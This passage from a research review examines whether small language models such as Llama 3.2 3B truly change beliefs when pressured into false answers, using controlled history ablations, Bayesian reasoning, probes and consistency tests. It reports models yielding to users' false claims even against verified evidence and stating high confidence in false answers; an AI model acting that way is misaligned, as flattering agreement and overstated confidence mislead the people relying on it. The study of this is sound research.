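In their most controlled comparison, Dutta and colleagues took conversations in which a model had adopted the false answer and changed only the history before the final question. That question always came with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. The table shows how many answers were correct:

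| History before the final question | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
| Original question and correct answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| Original question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| None | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

Replacing the conversation with a neutral reply raised Llama's correct answers from 16 to 42. Evidently the model could still produce the right answer but the conversation was stopping it, as one would expect from a temporary override. With the full conversation, Llama repeated the false answer 17 times and gave neither answer 13 times, so a failure to recover did not always mean that it still endorsed the false claim.

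Part of this result was almost certain in advance because each new conversation starts from the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. A model that answered two wordings correctly before the pressure should usually do so again without it. The 16 out of 46 is more informative because it shows how strongly the false answer persisted even after an instruction to ignore it. The exact number is uncertain, since an earlier run under different technical conditions gave 7 out of 46.

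The same pattern did not appear clearly in the other two models, Qwen and DeepSeek. They usually returned to the correct answer with the whole conversation still in the prompt, so removing it could not help much. Their differences of about 9 to 10 points were not statistically significant. Six other models that the team tested through online services, including Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, adopted the false answer in only 4% to 22% of eligible cases. In those 87 cases, the models then answered correctly 79 times with the conversation kept and 75 times in a fresh one. For most of these models, adopting the false answer looks even less like a lasting change than it does for Llama.

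Whether Llama changed its belief during the conversation depends on what "belief" means. A conversation can't change a belief stored in the weights, but if a belief belongs to the model together with its current prompt, Llama's may have changed until the prompt did. Measurements of Llama's output probabilities fit the second definition. In 41 conversations, the correct answer had a clear lead in probability before the pressure, and the false answer had a similar lead when Llama adopted it. In a fresh conversation, the correct answer regained almost all of its original lead. But these probabilities only measure what Llama is likely to write, so they can't distinguish believing the false answer from going along with the pressure.

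A genuine change of belief should also change a model's answers to related and reworded questions. One of the questions asks where Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated, and the pressure favours Belgrade over the correct answer, Sarajevo. A model that had come to believe it was Belgrade should also place the assassination in Serbia, and should answer Belgrade however the question is worded. Some models that adopted a false answer did not give it consistently across wordings. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted a false answer about who created *The Tyra Banks Show*. It later gave the right name when the researchers repeated the original question, but the false name when they reworded it. This looks more like two competing answers than a settled belief, old or new.

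### Reasonable updating and instability

Giving up a stored answer is sometimes the right thing to do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives a way to tell:

odds after the passage = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the passage is to appear if the supplied answer is true than if the stored answer is true. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a company is in Graz and 0.1 that it is in Salzburg, and a passage says it is in Salzburg. If the likelihood ratio is 20, the probability of Salzburg should rise to about 0.69, and the model should switch its answer.

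A paraphrase or a neutral sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any change in the answer is instability. The same is true when a discussion of Leibniz makes a model stop giving "Newton" as the answer to an unrelated question. A user's first objection may be some evidence against the model's answer, but repeating it adds little, because a mistaken user would repeat it too.

Most conflict tests cannot apply this standard because they do not establish how strong the evidence in the passage is. Dutta and colleagues came closer by adding evidence that people had checked. In 115 conversations where one of three small models had adopted a false answer, a true correction without evidence led to a correct answer 108 times. When the user instead made a false claim but included verified evidence against it, only 24 answers were correct. When the models started from a correct answer, the same combination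 left 22 of 115 answers correct. The models mostly followed the user's claim even when the evidence in the same message contradicted it, so if these switches were changes of belief, the evidence did not justify them.

The form of the claim also mattered. Two of the models repeated the false answer in 70 of 167 cases when the earlier conversation asserted it, but in only 13 when the conversation presented it as an unverified quotation. Most of this difference came from Llama. The difference is reasonable, since an unverified quotation is weaker evidence. Rewording the opening contradiction in the four-turn script lowered the rate at which models adopted the false answer by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the new wordings were more tentative, so part of that drop may also be reasonable.

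Treating the stable answer as the true belief can make a system worse at learning from its users. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule for cases where a model reverses its answer. The system repeats the question in two wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and returns the answer if they agree or abstains if they don't. With Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, this removed the only two persistent false answers among 200 cases. But on a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, correct responses fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh conversations contained none of the correcting evidence.

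Training for stability could have the same drawback. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method might be misused to protect wrong information from correction. They tested the trained model on misleading contexts, but a fair assessment would also need contexts that correctly contradict what it learned. Dies and colleagues likewise describe their score as a measurement rather than a target, since a false belief that resists all counterevidence would be very stable.

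### What a sense of truth would need

To have a sense of truth, a model would need to distinguish true from false internally and use that distinction when it answers. The probe by Dies and colleagues is a step towards finding such a distinction, because it can often classify sentences from a model's internal state. However, a probe may detect another property that often accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence is. To rule this out, researchers could test the probe on unfamiliar truths and popular falsehoods. They could also check whether a probe trained on sentences about cities still works on sentences about medicines.

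The probabilities should also be consistent with one another. Dies and colleagues found that no more than 0.21% of the pairs they measured obeyed all of their rules of probability exactly, although the corrections needed were typically only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. This near-coherence is encouraging, but it does not establish that the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher would have to change the model's internal state and see whether its answers change accordingly under many wordings. Dutta and colleagues tried to restore correct answers by intervening inside the network, but failed in all 13 cases. Such a small sample cannot rule out that another intervention would work.

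Asking models how sure they are can't replace testing whether their answers stay the same. In the conversations where Dutta and colleagues also recorded internal states, 123 of 124 false answers under pressure came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

With a reliable internal marker, researchers could separate override from revision more directly. They could give the model a passage that places Varnholt Optics in Salzburg, then check the marker for "Varnholt Optics is in Graz" when the model answers Salzburg. If the marker still classified the Graz sentence as true, the model would be following the passage without accepting it. If both the marker and the model's answers to related questions had changed, researchers would have a much stronger case that the model had changed its belief for the length of that conversation.
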